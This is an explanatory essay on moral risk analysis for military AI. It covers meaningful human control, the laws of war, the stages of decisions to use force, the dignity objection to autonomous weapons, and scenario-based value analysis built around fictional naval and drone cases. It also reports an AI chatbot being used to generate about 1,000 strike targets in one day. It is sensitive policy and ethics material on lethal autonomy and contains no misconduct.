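# Moral risk analysis for military AI: finding the moral issues that arise when autonomous weapons operate

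## What a moral risk analysis is

A moral risk analysis is a structured search for situations in which a military AI system will affect what people value or force a choice between values. Analysts carry it out before the system goes into service, so that designers know which situations call for a human decision and can build the system accordingly. The name comes from TNO, the Dutch institute for applied scientific research. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) uses the name for one step of a method for designing military AI.

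Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed armed vessel to guard the approach to a harbour, with orders to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. At night, a fast boat heads straight for the harbour without lights and doesn't answer the radio, which fits the threat profile. It also sits low in the water because it is carrying thirty people, one of whom is waving a shirt. Nobody who wrote the orders had considered a boat full of people fleeing something. In about a minute, the boat will be close enough for any bomb on board to damage the quay.

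An analysis made beforehand should have identified this case, or a similar one. The analysts would have noted that small craft in those waters may carry civilians in distress, and that the safety of the people on the quay then conflicts with the safety of the people in the boat. They would have recorded who should decide, how long that person would have, what the cameras would need to show, and what the vessel should do if the radio link failed. The designers might have responded by having the vessel alert a watch officer at twice the distance, or by barring it from carrying a gun in waters that refugees cross. Without the analysis, the output of a threat classifier determines what happens, even though no one decided that it should.

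### Weapons, software and teams

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. This is close to the wording of the US Department of Defense, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats as an example of the standard view. The definition does not require AI, and it covers machines that armed forces have had for decades, such as landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar signals. A weapon that its operator can override still counts if it can fire without the operator's input. A weapon also counts even if its target parameters were set in advance, according to the *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from talks between states under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The patrol vessel is therefore an autonomous weapon even though a commander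 wrote its orders.

In September 2026 the expert group in those talks agreed on a description of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems that refers to weapons and technological components "operating together". The international lawyer Aurel Sari saw a difficulty in that phrase. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari wrote that in a networked force one sensor may spot a candidate target, another node may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to say in advance what makes up the weapon. This is also a difficulty for moral risk analysis, because the analyst has to draw a boundary around the system before looking for moral risks within it.

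A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision which a person then takes. It may compare courses of action or estimate the civilian harm from a strike. The software does not fire weapons itself, but van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a display which sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead a commander to use force. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot from the company Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. One officer checking all of them without sleep would have had about 86 seconds for each. A staff would share the work, but a person can still be formally responsible for a decision without having enough time to make it.

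Van Diggelen and colleagues prefer to look at the human-machine team, which is one or more people and one or more machines working together over a longer period towards a common objective. They give three reasons why armed forces want machines in such teams to act on their own: an enemy may jam the radio link, events may move too fast for a remote operator, or there may be too many machines for the available operators. Each of these situations also makes it harder to get a human decision when a moral question comes up.

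### The rules of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains three rules that apply to every attack, including the one involving the patrol vessel. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the rule concerns what a commander could foresee, civilian deaths alone do not make an attack unlawful. *Precaution in attack* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means and methods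 that keep civilian harm low, and to warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

That last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that acts alone, because the facts can change after the human decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these rules, gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus carries soldiers for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries the soldiers, but a weapon that matches shapes will not detect the change. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to forbid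 their use against people.

The rules also leave much undecided when the facts are uncertain. Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and there may be families inside. The soldiers can call in artillery or an air strike, approach and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. The air strike is safest for the soldiers and most dangerous for any families, while withdrawal leaves the building to the enemy. Van Diggelen and colleagues judge that distinction and proportionality offer little guidance here. The rules exclude some choices, but they don't specify how much extra danger soldiers should accept to protect people who may not be there.

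### Meaningful human control

In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". Roughly, the phrase means that people with enough time, information and authority make the moral decisions and can answer for them. Researchers disagree about how to define it precisely.

The TNO version starts from the decision, which van Diggelen and colleagues call moral if it affects human values, directly or further down the chain of decisions. Holding back can be a moral decision, and so can passing the choice to someone else. Control is meaningful when people are in a position to make all moral decisions and machines make none, although a machine may carry out a decision that a person has already made. A guided torpedo that hits its target is carrying out a decision, because a person chose the target before launch. A naval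 mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature is a less clear case, because its target is described more loosely. The patrol vessel's orders mention only a "threat", which leaves even more room for interpretation. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that no sharp line separates carrying out a decision from making one, and they leave the matter to expert judgement.

This version requires more than naming a person as the decision-maker. For example, if an autonomous car unexpectedly hands control to its driver in a difficult spot on a motorway, the driver doesn't have the time or awareness to act, and is then blamed for a design fault. Researchers call this position a "moral crumple zone".

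One part of the definition is hard to reconcile with the rest. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that keeping machines out of moral decisions rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome. Taken literally, this would forbid decision support, since recommendations are meant to influence the outcome. Yet they also endorse decision support as a joint activity of person and machine. The definition would be easier to defend if it allowed machines to inform moral decisions but not settle them.

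The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start instead from theories of moral responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) they set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. The patrol vessel meets this condition if it holds fire whenever the passengers on a boat give its commander good reason to hold fire, and acts differently when the boat carries explosives.
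- *Tracing*: what the system does leads back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands its capabilities and likely effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Under both accounts, it would be wrong for a vessel's officer to approve every shot based on a red dot that looks the same whatever the target boat carries. The accounts differ on a vessel that detects people in distress and holds its fire without human input. On the tracking and tracing account, this vessel can be under meaningful human control, provided that someone with the right understanding is responsible for it. The TNO account requires a person to have decided beforehand to spare such boats. If the vessel's software reached that result by weighing the considerations itself, then on this account a machine has made a moral decision, even if the result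 is welcome. An analyst who follows TNO will therefore look for decisions to assign to people, whereas one who follows Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven will look for the reasons and facts the system must respond to.

Either way, a person can exercise control before the moral problem arises (*prior control*) or while it is occurring (*real-time control*). Before a surveillance drone takes off, for example, a commander can forbid it to fly low over civilians. During the flight, an operator who sees civilians on the drone's camera can send it higher. The commander has time to think but must guess at the circumstances, while the operator can see them if the link works but may have only seconds to act. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. However, a commander can decide in advance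 only about situations that somebody has thought of.

### The place of the analysis in the design cycle

Moral risk analysis supplies that foresight in the TNO method, which runs in repeated rounds of analysis, design and evaluation. The analysis phase begins with the technology: what data the sensors provide, how the system interprets them, what goals it pursues and how it learns. These features affect how well people can predict what the system will do. Software that follows preprogrammed instructions usually behaves the same way each time, while a system that adapts to its surroundings is harder to predict and therefore to control.

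Next, the designers work with military experts to analyze the context and the task. They establish who makes moral decisions and when, with what information and under what time pressure. They write scenarios of the mission as planned and what-if scenarios in which something goes wrong.

Moral risk analysis comes next because it needs those scenarios. The analysts go through them with a list of values and mark the decision points where values conflict. From these points, the designers learn where and when the system needs human control. They can then limit the conditions in which the system may operate (its "moral operational design domain") or choose a suitable division of tasks between people and machines (a "team design pattern"). Laboratory evaluation then shows whether people in the team really have control, and the next round starts from what the designers learned.

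Van Diggelen and colleagues describe moral risk analysis in one paragraph, with no scale for ranking the risks and no rule for when to stop searching for them. Safety engineers, defence ministries and social scientists have more detailed procedures for parts of the same task, though few of them use TNO's name for it.

### Moral, safety and legal risk

A safety risk is the chance that a system does harm by failing or by behaving in a way its designers did not intend. A legal risk is the chance that its use breaks the law. Moral risk overlaps with both, but it can remain even when the system works as intended and its use is legal.

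For example, suppose the surveillance drone flies low over an area, as the operation plan specifies, and the flight is lawful, but civilians turn out to be living there. The drone has not malfunctioned, and the rules on attack do not apply because it is not attacking anything. Someone still has to choose between a thorough inspection and the privacy of the people below. A reliability test would not reveal that choice, and a legal review might miss it.

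The patrol vessel poses all three risks at once. Mistaking refugees for attackers is a safety failure, and firing on them may break the law. Engineers can reduce both dangers with a better classifier. But as long as the classifier makes any errors, someone has to set the level of certainty at which the vessel fires, and a level that spares more refugees also lets more bombs through. Setting that level is a moral decision in the TNO sense, even though it looks like a technical one.

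In a summary of the TNO chapter, Van Diggelen (2023) suggested that research on meaningful human control may be where safety research was when cars, aircraft and factories were new, before safety officers, training programmes and technical standards existed.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have not filled the gap with an international standard. Reuters, in a story on ThePrint, quoted a draft from the talks that called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which leaves the amount of control to the circumstances. Shortly before the expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, US and Russian diplomats secured the removal of a requirement for human review before attacks on AI-selected targets, according to anonymous sources in the Washington Post story that Yu summarised. In November, a review conference of the convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord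 by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Russia had refused the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Lex International. By the end of the year, states had agreed on a description of the weapons but had no binding definition of human control over them.

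## Conceptual analysis: what makes a situation morally significant

Before interviewing soldiers or running a simulation, an analyst can settle some questions by argument alone: which decisions count as moral, whether a given machine makes them, and which features of a situation change the moral assessment. Mistakes here carry over into the later work. For example, an interviewer who thinks only firing a weapon is a moral matter won't ask about the software that generated the target list.

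### Testing the definition

TNO defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, directly or indirectly, so the term covers more than life-and-death decisions. For van Diggelen and colleagues, these values include physical integrity, privacy, freedom and safety, but also comradeship and patriotism. They may be the decision-maker's own or someone else's.

This definition works well for decisions far removed from the use of force. Suppose an engineer is choosing pictures to train a classifier to tell fishing boats from attack craft, and leaves out boats with outboard motors because few such pictures exist. Two years later the classifier labels a fishing boat as an attack craft, and a captain orders his crew to fire, killing the people aboard. The TNO definition covers both the engineer's choice and the captain's order, whereas an analyst who counted only decisions to use force as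 morally significant would examine only the order. Correcting the engineer's choice would have been the easier way to prevent the deaths.

However, the definition may cover nearly everything. Van Diggelen and colleagues give locomotion as an example of a task that a machine can do alone because it isn't morally sensitive. Yet a ground robot might have to choose between a short route through a village, which intrudes on the people who live there, and a longer one, which keeps soldiers waiting in a dangerous place. The framework reserves all moral decisions for people, so read literally, it would require someone to approve each street on the robot's route.

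TNO researchers have given different answers on whether a drone may choose its own altitude. Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control of drones*, thought it reasonable to let an unarmed surveillance drone choose between flying high and low, although flying low might upset the people below. In the later TNO framework, which shares two authors with that study, a person makes this choice once civilians come into view.

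One narrower criterion restricts the values that count. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), for example, want a moral agent, not an artificial one, to make decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity and property. This criterion is easy to apply, but it leaves out cases such as a drone filming families in their homes. Miller (2025) holds that the use of lethal force is necessarily morally significant. On that view, an analyst's list of morally significant situations must at least include uses of lethal force, but the list would need other situations too.

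Another option is to count only decisions in which values conflict, as the TNO analysis does when it marks decision points. This removes many trivial choices, but an analyst who relies on it may overlook plain errors. Shooting a fisherman by mistake serves no value, so the outcome involves no conflict, although values did conflict earlier, when someone chose how certain the system had to be before it fired.

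An analyst who counts only effects that the decision-maker could foresee may miss the issues the analysis is meant to find, which are those nobody has foreseen. Foreseeability is still a sensible test of blame, and Steen and colleagues treat foresight as part of the information a person needs in order to be responsible.

It is probably best to use the wide definition to collect candidate situations and the narrower criteria to decide which of them need a human decision. The robot's route would then go on the list, but the analyst could leave it to the machine after establishing that no one's safety depends on it and the residents don't object.

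### Carrying out a decision and making one

Once a decision counts as moral, the next question is whether the machine makes it. Asking what a person decided in advance makes the answer clearer for van Diggelen and colleagues' three naval weapons.

| Weapon | What a person settled | What remained open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guided torpedo | This ship, now | The course to the ship |
| Mine with an acoustic trigger | A type of ship and a place | Which ship of that type, and when |
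| Vessel that attacks "threats" | An area and a general purpose | What counts as a threat, which boat, and when |

The torpedo carries out the officer's decision only while its seeker stays locked on the ship the officer chose. If it lost that ship and locked onto another, no person would have chosen the second ship.

The mine also carries out a decision, though a less specific one. Matching a sound to a stored signature is a measurement and requires no interpretation. But weeks may pass between the laying of the mine and the explosion, and by then the ship may have surrendered or may be carrying prisoners. The decision still belongs to the person who laid the mine, who couldn't have known this. An analyst therefore needs to establish both whether a human made the decision and whether the facts behind it can change before the weapon acts.

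No sensor measures "threat", so the vessel's software has to rely on things that sensors can measure. Miller argues that software can at best follow non-moral *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for moral requirements. One of Miller's examples is a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light-blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. For the vessel guarding the harbour, the proxies might be speed, heading, missing lights and radio silence. If the commander knew these proxies and approved them, the vessel resembles a mine with a longer target description, and the commander made the bad decision to fire on fast, dark, silent boats. But if a classifier learned from examples which boats to treat as threats, perhaps nobody decided that a boat like the refugees' should count as one. In that case, on the TNO account, the machine has made a moral decision.

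Miller would describe the last case differently, arguing that a machine can't respond to moral reasons at all, so its selections always rest on the judgements of its programmers and commanders. In both accounts a morally responsible person is in control, but the TNO description is more useful to a designer because it shows where a judgement is missing. One practical test is to describe twenty boats to the commander and ask which of them the vessel would attack, since a commander who can't answer has not made the decision.

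### The 24 stages of a decision to use force

The commander is only one of many people involved. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, drew the whole process as an iceberg for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The visible tip is the execution of the mission, and below the waterline are the decisions that people make before they deploy a weapon. The full list, which also appeared in Spanish as UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), runs from the bottom of the iceberg to the top:

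- *Political level* (2 stages): deciding that military intervention is necessary, and setting political objectives.
- *Strategic level* (4): setting the campaign's military objectives, a threshold for civilian casualties, the categories of target and the rules of engagement, which state when and how forces may use force.
- *Operational level* (7): turning the strategy into concrete objectives, then analysing, validating, nominating and prioritising targets, choosing weapons and estimating the collateral damage, and approving the targets.
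- *Tactical planning* (5): working out the details of the target, the effects of the weapons, the contingencies, the equipment and the briefing.
- *Execution* (6): searching for the target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, checking the attack against the rules, attacking or calling off the attack, and assessing the result.

Some moral decisions are made far from the point of attack, such as where to set the casualty threshold. This is the number of civilian casualties an operation may cause before the commander has to ask a higher authority for permission. The threshold determines who has to judge whether an attack is proportionate, and a high one leaves more of these judgments to lower-ranking officers. UNIDIR stresses that the threshold doesn't show whether the attack is proportionate.

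In the harbour case, the watch officer acts during the execution stages and has about a minute. People working on earlier stages had months in which they could have kept small craft off the list of targets, written a warning shot into the rules of engagement, or planned for a boat in distress. UNIDIR's examples of contingencies are the loss of a supply ship, the loss of communications and a failure to reach every objective. These all concern one's own force, and a moral risk analysis would also include what could go wrong for civilians.

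Decision support software can be used at many of these stages. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) warned that people may lose some of their capacity for judgement in context if such software increasingly guides the assessments behind an attack. A person may still approve each strike, but the software's ranking of targets has already determined which strikes come up for approval.

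Amoroso and Tamburrini instead agree with the Estonian and Finnish delegations to the UN talks that the crucial point is the last interaction between a person and the weapon before it delivers force. This emphasis is reasonable because only someone at that point can react to a fact that has just come to light. But that person can choose only among the options that earlier decisions have left. An analyst should therefore examine the last interaction closely, then work backwards to the earlier decisions.

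The iceberg begins with the political decision to intervene, so it leaves out the engineers who trained the classifier in peacetime. It also leaves out self-defence and direct contact with the enemy, where targets appear during the fighting and nobody has time for a planning cycle.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it may be difficult or impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. Suppose the harbour vessel sinks the refugees' boat and thirty people drown, even though the people who planned, built and operated the vessel each did something reasonable. The planner wrote "threat" and assumed the engineers would define it. The engineers set the confidence level at a value that had worked in trials, the commander relied on the trials, and the watch officer relied on the commander.

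Miller argues that responsibility is collective. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does, and designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. This makes it harder for each of them to blame the others, but it does little to prevent the harm, because nobody in the example knew enough to see the danger.

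An analyst should therefore look at the points where one person's work passes to another. For each handover, the analyst can record what the first person knew, what the second needed to know, and whether they received it. If the commander had learned that the trials included no crowded boats, the vessel might have stayed in port.

### How context changes the assessment

The same decision can be harmless in one situation and grave in another. Van Diggelen and colleagues list the factors that matter most in military settings: whether civilians are present, whether the action is defensive or offensive, whether it is lethal, whether the target is human, how uncertain the situation is, what tactics the enemy uses, and how the public will see it. Miller adds properties of the weapon, such as its range, its payload size, the quality of its sensor data, and whether it keeps learning during a mission.

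Consider the apartment building with Taliban fighters on the roof, a case that van Diggelen and colleagues take from the philosopher Michael Walzer:

- *Civilians*: there may be none, one family or several. If the soldiers knew the building was empty, the air strike would be much easier to defend.
- *Defence*: the soldiers are under fire, which gives them a strong claim to shoot back. But they can also withdraw, so destroying the building isn't necessary for their survival.
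- *Lethality*: artillery may kill everyone inside, whereas aimed fire threatens mainly the people on the roof.
- *Uncertainty*: the soldiers can reduce it by going closer, and they pay for the information with danger to themselves.
- *Deception*: the fighters may have chosen the building because there are families in it, either as protection or in the hope that the Americans will kill them. That shifts some of the blame to the fighters, but the families are no less innocent for it.

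The remaining question is how much risk soldiers should accept for the sake of civilians. The philosopher Jeff McMahan reports that Walzer and Avishai Margalit think the soldiers should try to get close enough to find out who is inside or to aim directly at the fighters, rather than pull back and call for artillery. Their opponents give priority to the soldiers' safety, often to defend artillery or air attacks in such cases. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a soldier's job includes accepting danger to avoid killing strangers. The colonel who described the case thought withdrawal was sometimes right, because there would be other chances to attack the fighters.

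If a robot could climb the stairs and see who was inside, nobody would have to choose between a soldier's life and a family's, and the argument for the air strike would lose most of its force. But the radio link may fail inside a building, and the robot might then be out of contact with its operator when it opened a door and found people behind it.

### One drone, four ethical theories

An analyst's moral outlook also affects which issues they notice. Steen and colleagues examined one fictional case from four ethical perspectives. In it, two soldiers on a UN-backed peace mission use an unarmed, self-flying drone to watch an area where insurgents operate. A tablet shows them the drone's findings and other information. The soldiers must work out who is a combatant, and what they report may lead to an attack.

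*Utilitarians* judge actions by their outcomes. Steen and colleagues imagine a drone that gives each option a score,

u = 5t + 3p + r,

where t is the safety of the troops, p the goodwill of the local population and r the drone's chance of getting back to base. High flight rates 2, 0 and 2 on these measures, for a total of 12. Low flight rates 2, −2 and 1, for a total of 5, so the drone flies high.

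The weights make no difference here, because high flight is at least as good on every measure. But suppose low flight protected the troops better and rated 4 for their safety. It would then score 15 and win. If the weight of the population's goodwill were raised from 3 to 5, low flight would score 11 and lose. The choice of altitude would depend on how much the villagers' goodwill counts against the soldiers' safety, so whoever set the weights would have made the moral decision. This suggests that it is reasonable to leave the altitude to the drone when any sensible weights give the same answer.

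*Deontologists* start from duties and rights. Their version of the tablet reminds the soldiers of a duty that may apply, such as protecting civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention, and suggests consulting a commander. The issues are conflicts between duties and the position of a soldier who has to both obey orders and use judgement. A record of the consultation would help anyone who later had to reconstruct the decision.

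*Relational ethics* concerns the ties between people. If the drone films a hospital, the tablet might show the manager's name and face, along with information that the hospital also employs local people and distributes food and water. Damage to the hospital would affect many people besides its patients. It is hard to know where to stop tracing these ties, and the enemy may have planted some of the information.

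*Virtue ethics* concerns character and how people develop it. Here the tablet might remind the operator of a relevant virtue, or of an officer who behaved well in a similar situation. An analyst using this approach will ask how a year of using the tablet affects the operator's judgement. Any damage would develop over many decisions, so a search through individual scenarios could easily miss it.

Steen and colleagues present all this as a thought experiment. They don't know whether soldiers could use four perspectives during an operation, or who would decide when the perspectives conflict. These problems are less serious for an analyst at a desk, who doesn't need to choose one perspective and can list every issue found by using any of them.

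### The dignity objection

Some critics believe that a list of this kind, however long, will miss the main wrong. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns (2017) distinguished whether machines *can* select targets properly from whether they *should*. Heyns conceded that machines might avoid atrocities that people commit out of fear or revenge, and that human compliance with the laws of war is "appallingly low". He would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they selected targets better than people and saved many lives, because he thought they violate the rights to life and dignity.

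Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, explain in Kantian terms why it is wrong for autonomous weapons to kill people. A machine with no conception of what it means to take a life reduces its victim to a data point, and so treats a person as an object. This applies to enemy soldiers as much as to civilians. The ICRC blog post *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) argues more simply that ending a human life requires a conscience.

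If this is right, a risk score can't capture the wrong. Suppose engineers improve a weapon so that it kills a civilian in one in every 100,000 attacks instead of one in every 1,000. The risk to civilians falls a hundredfold, but each time the weapon selects and kills an enemy soldier, the offence against dignity is the same as before.

One reply is that it makes no difference to the dead who or what killed them. Rosert and Sauer answer that it matters to the person dying, whose death becomes arbitrary if nobody meant it, and even more to the society that does the killing. When no soldier has to live with the act, that society may lose touch with humanitarian norms. This second point is a prediction about consequences, so a risk analysis could include it.

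Other critics find the concept too vague, and Sharkey (2018) reviews several of them. Rosert and Sauer respond that "civilian" and "proportionality" are also vague, and that the laws of war depend on both.

The most damaging reply to the dignity objection is that it doesn't single out autonomous weapons. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, points out that its supporters have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity. Leveringhaus likewise concluded that some of the main ethical arguments fail to separate these weapons from established ones, and that the present problem is autonomous weapons' unpredictability. Like an autonomous weapon, an artillery shell can't understand what a human life is. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, proposes that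 critics should object to the machine's lack of consciousness rather than its inability to think, but artillery shells also lack consciousness.

The shell differs in that a person chose where to send it. The objection is therefore weak against the torpedo but much stronger against a vessel that selects for itself whom to attack. It depends on the distinction between carrying out a decision and making one, which is hard to draw. It also applies only to weapons that attack people, not to an interceptor that shoots down missiles.

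Within those limits, the objection shows that a low risk score can't by itself justify a weapon. How the analyst should respond depends on whether dignity is an absolute bar or one weighty value among others. If it is a bar, the analyst should ask whether a weapon violates dignity before estimating any risk, and some weapons will be unacceptable under all conditions of use. If it is one value among others, it belongs on the list with safety and privacy, and someone has to decide how many lives saved would outweigh it.

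### How often the issues arise

An analyst can work out by argument that a fast boat without lights may be carrying refugees, but not whether such boats come once in ten years or three nights a week. The analyst also can't deduce what thirty people in a low boat look like on an infrared camera, or whether a tired watch officer would notice the one waving a shirt. Steen and colleagues invented the numbers in their sum for illustration. To replace them, an analyst needs help from people who know the waters, the weapon and the watch officer's job.

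## Scenario analysis: finding the decisions where values conflict

In a scenario analysis, people who know a mission go through a written account of it to find its decision points. The account only needs enough detail for a sailor to object that the camera would never show what the account describes, or for a fisherman to explain why a dozen boats might turn round at once. It doesn't have to predict what will happen.

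### Origins in two design methods

The attention to values comes from *value-sensitive design*, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as something important to people in their lives, with a focus on ethics. The method combines conceptual analysis of the values, empirical study of the people concerned, and technical study of how a design helps or hinders those values. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but feel its effects. The people a weapon might hit are indirect stakeholders, so a design team is least likely to meet them even though they have the most to lose.

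The stories come from *scenario-based design*, in which designers describe someone using a product before it exists. Friedman and colleagues describe *value scenarios*, which extend these stories to indirect stakeholders and to the effects of long and widespread use. In one, a father secretly installs an app that lets him read his teenage son's messages. He finds nothing wrong, but he learns things about the son's best friend that the friend's parents probably don't know. Then the son finds out, and their relationship never quite recovers. A story written only to test the app could have stopped when the father read the first message, leaving out the effects on the friend and on the relationship.

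### Mapping the work

Before writing any stories, the analysts map the people, tasks, tools and constraints of the mission. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest *cognitive work analysis*, a framework that Jens Rasmussen and others developed at the Risø laboratory in Denmark from studies of people at work. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, lists its five parts. For an armed vessel that guards a warship, they might cover the following:

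- *Work domain*: the purposes and resources of the operation, such as protecting the ship, letting people fish, the radar, the gun and the shallow water.
- *Control tasks*: what the team has to do in each recurring situation, for example identify a boat that comes close.
- *Strategies*: the different ways of doing it, such as using the camera, hailing the boat or calling the harbour master.
- *Social organisation and cooperation*: which person or machine does each part.
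- *Worker competencies*: what they have to know, such as what local fishing boats look like at night.

Until the fourth part, the analysts do not specify whether a person or a machine does a task. This suits a moral risk analysis because that choice is often the point in dispute.

The map describes the limits within which people act, so it still applies when they change how they do the job. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) gives an example from navigation. Edwin Hutchins recorded, step by step, how a crew worked out their ship's position. When the gyrocompass failed, the crew reorganised the task so much that the record no longer matched what they did, but a map of the instruments, charts and skills on board would still have applied.

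The framework also includes a grid that pairs recurring situations with the functions a team has to perform. An analyst could try to write a scenario for every cell, or at least notice which cells are empty. For instance, few people would think, unprompted, of a scenario where the team has to rescue someone while the radio link is down.

Naikar concedes that the framework is hard to learn and to apply well, and that its newer uses, such as designing teams, lack empirical evaluation. The 2023 paper leaves ethical debates aside, so analysts must supply the moral values themselves.

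### Writing the scenarios

The analysts start with the expected course of the mission. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) contains a fictional example built around decision points, in which a commander entrusts a casualty to an uncrewed ground vehicle and the vehicle offers three evacuation routes. Even though everything is going to plan, somebody has to weigh the casualty's welfare against tactical necessity to choose a route.

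The next step is to write what-if scenarios, in which something changes or goes wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote five variants of a mission in which soldiers and dog-shaped robots respond to an explosion in a block of flats. In these variants, the robot works within a soldier's sight, works out of sight, searches a house partly on its own, helps sort casualties by urgency, or loses its network connection. Only the lost connection is a fault. The other variants change how much the soldier can see or how much the robot does alone, which can create a moral problem even when all the equipment works.

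It helps to leave the moral problem unstated in the scenario. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a study of social robots, the researchers removed references to moral values from their four scenarios to avoid steering the participants. Each participant then worked alone for about ten minutes per scenario to identify the values.

### Walking through the scenarios

The analysts also draw up a list of values. Friedman and colleagues think a ready-made list gives people a quick start, but warn that it will be incomplete and may draw attention away from equally important values. The list should also state whose value each one is, because an entry that read only "safety" could hide differences between the people affected. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in a primer on value-sensitive design for autonomous weapons, discusses pistols that have the safety catch in the trigger.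 The catch protects the user and bystanders from accidental shots. But the user can also fire sooner, without moving a separate lever, which may make the pistol less safe for the person in front of it.

Soldiers, ethicists and people who speak for civilians then go through each scenario together and stop at every choice. They ask what each option would protect and whom it would harm. If serving one value would compromise another, they have found a decision point. In an example from van Diggelen and colleagues, a robot that inspects a house for terrorist activity may sacrifice the residents' privacy for the safety of the community.

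For each decision point, the group records who decides, what that person knows and how long they have. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues) classifies methods of control by how long before the outcome they are applied: more than a day, between ten seconds and a day, or less than ten seconds. The middle band is too wide for this purpose because it groups an officer who has eleven seconds with one who has an afternoon, so it is better to record the actual time.

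A junior sailor may be reluctant to contradict a captain. Friedman and colleagues advise giving less powerful participants ways to contribute with as little risk as possible. For example, participants could write down their answers anonymously before discussing them.

### Why participants need to be immersed

If an analyst asks a naval officer whether civilian lives matter, the officer will say yes, but the analyst still won't know what the officer would do about a silent boat two miles away. Friedman and colleagues point out that people can't describe many of their ideas when asked directly, and recommend asking about a hypothetical situation or an everyday event. Heijnen and colleagues add that people's first judgements of right and wrong are often implicit and emotional, and suggest that scenarios and simulations might help people put these judgements into words.

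Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore want participants to be immersed enough in a scenario to appreciate its tensions. Participants can go through the story step by step, help write it, or experience it in virtual reality, as eight soldiers did in the TNO project. Changing roles may also help. In a study that Friedman and colleagues describe, participants first imagined being a parent who tracks a teenager's phone, then a parent whose teenager's friend has a tracked phone. A naval officer could likewise play the officer on watch on the warship, then the person steering a fishing boat.

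There is some experimental support for using stories. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of an AI system for consumer health. One group worked unaided, another first read short stories about the system, and a third discussed such stories with simulated experts. The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and measured how widely the answers were spread, using Shannon entropy:

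H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that fall into type i. With 17 types, the highest possible score is 4.09. The unaided group scored 2.33, the readers 2.93 and the discussion group 3.70. These scores are what one would get by spreading the answers evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types. In the unaided group, 79% of the answers concerned well-being, loss of a service or benefit, or privacy. Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, political harms or violence that technology makes easier.

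The study was small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement). Entropy measures how varied the harms are, not how likely or serious they are. The stories described harms, so participants may have repeated some of them. The results favour reading and discussing concrete stories, but they don't show that immersion was the cause.

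### A constructed example: guarding a warship

The ships, people and distances in this example are fictional. Its outline resembles a scenario van Diggelen presented at a NATO seminar (*Meaningful Human Control*, 2019). In that scenario, small craft approach a warship. Some are probably fishing boats, and a faster one is probably an attack craft.

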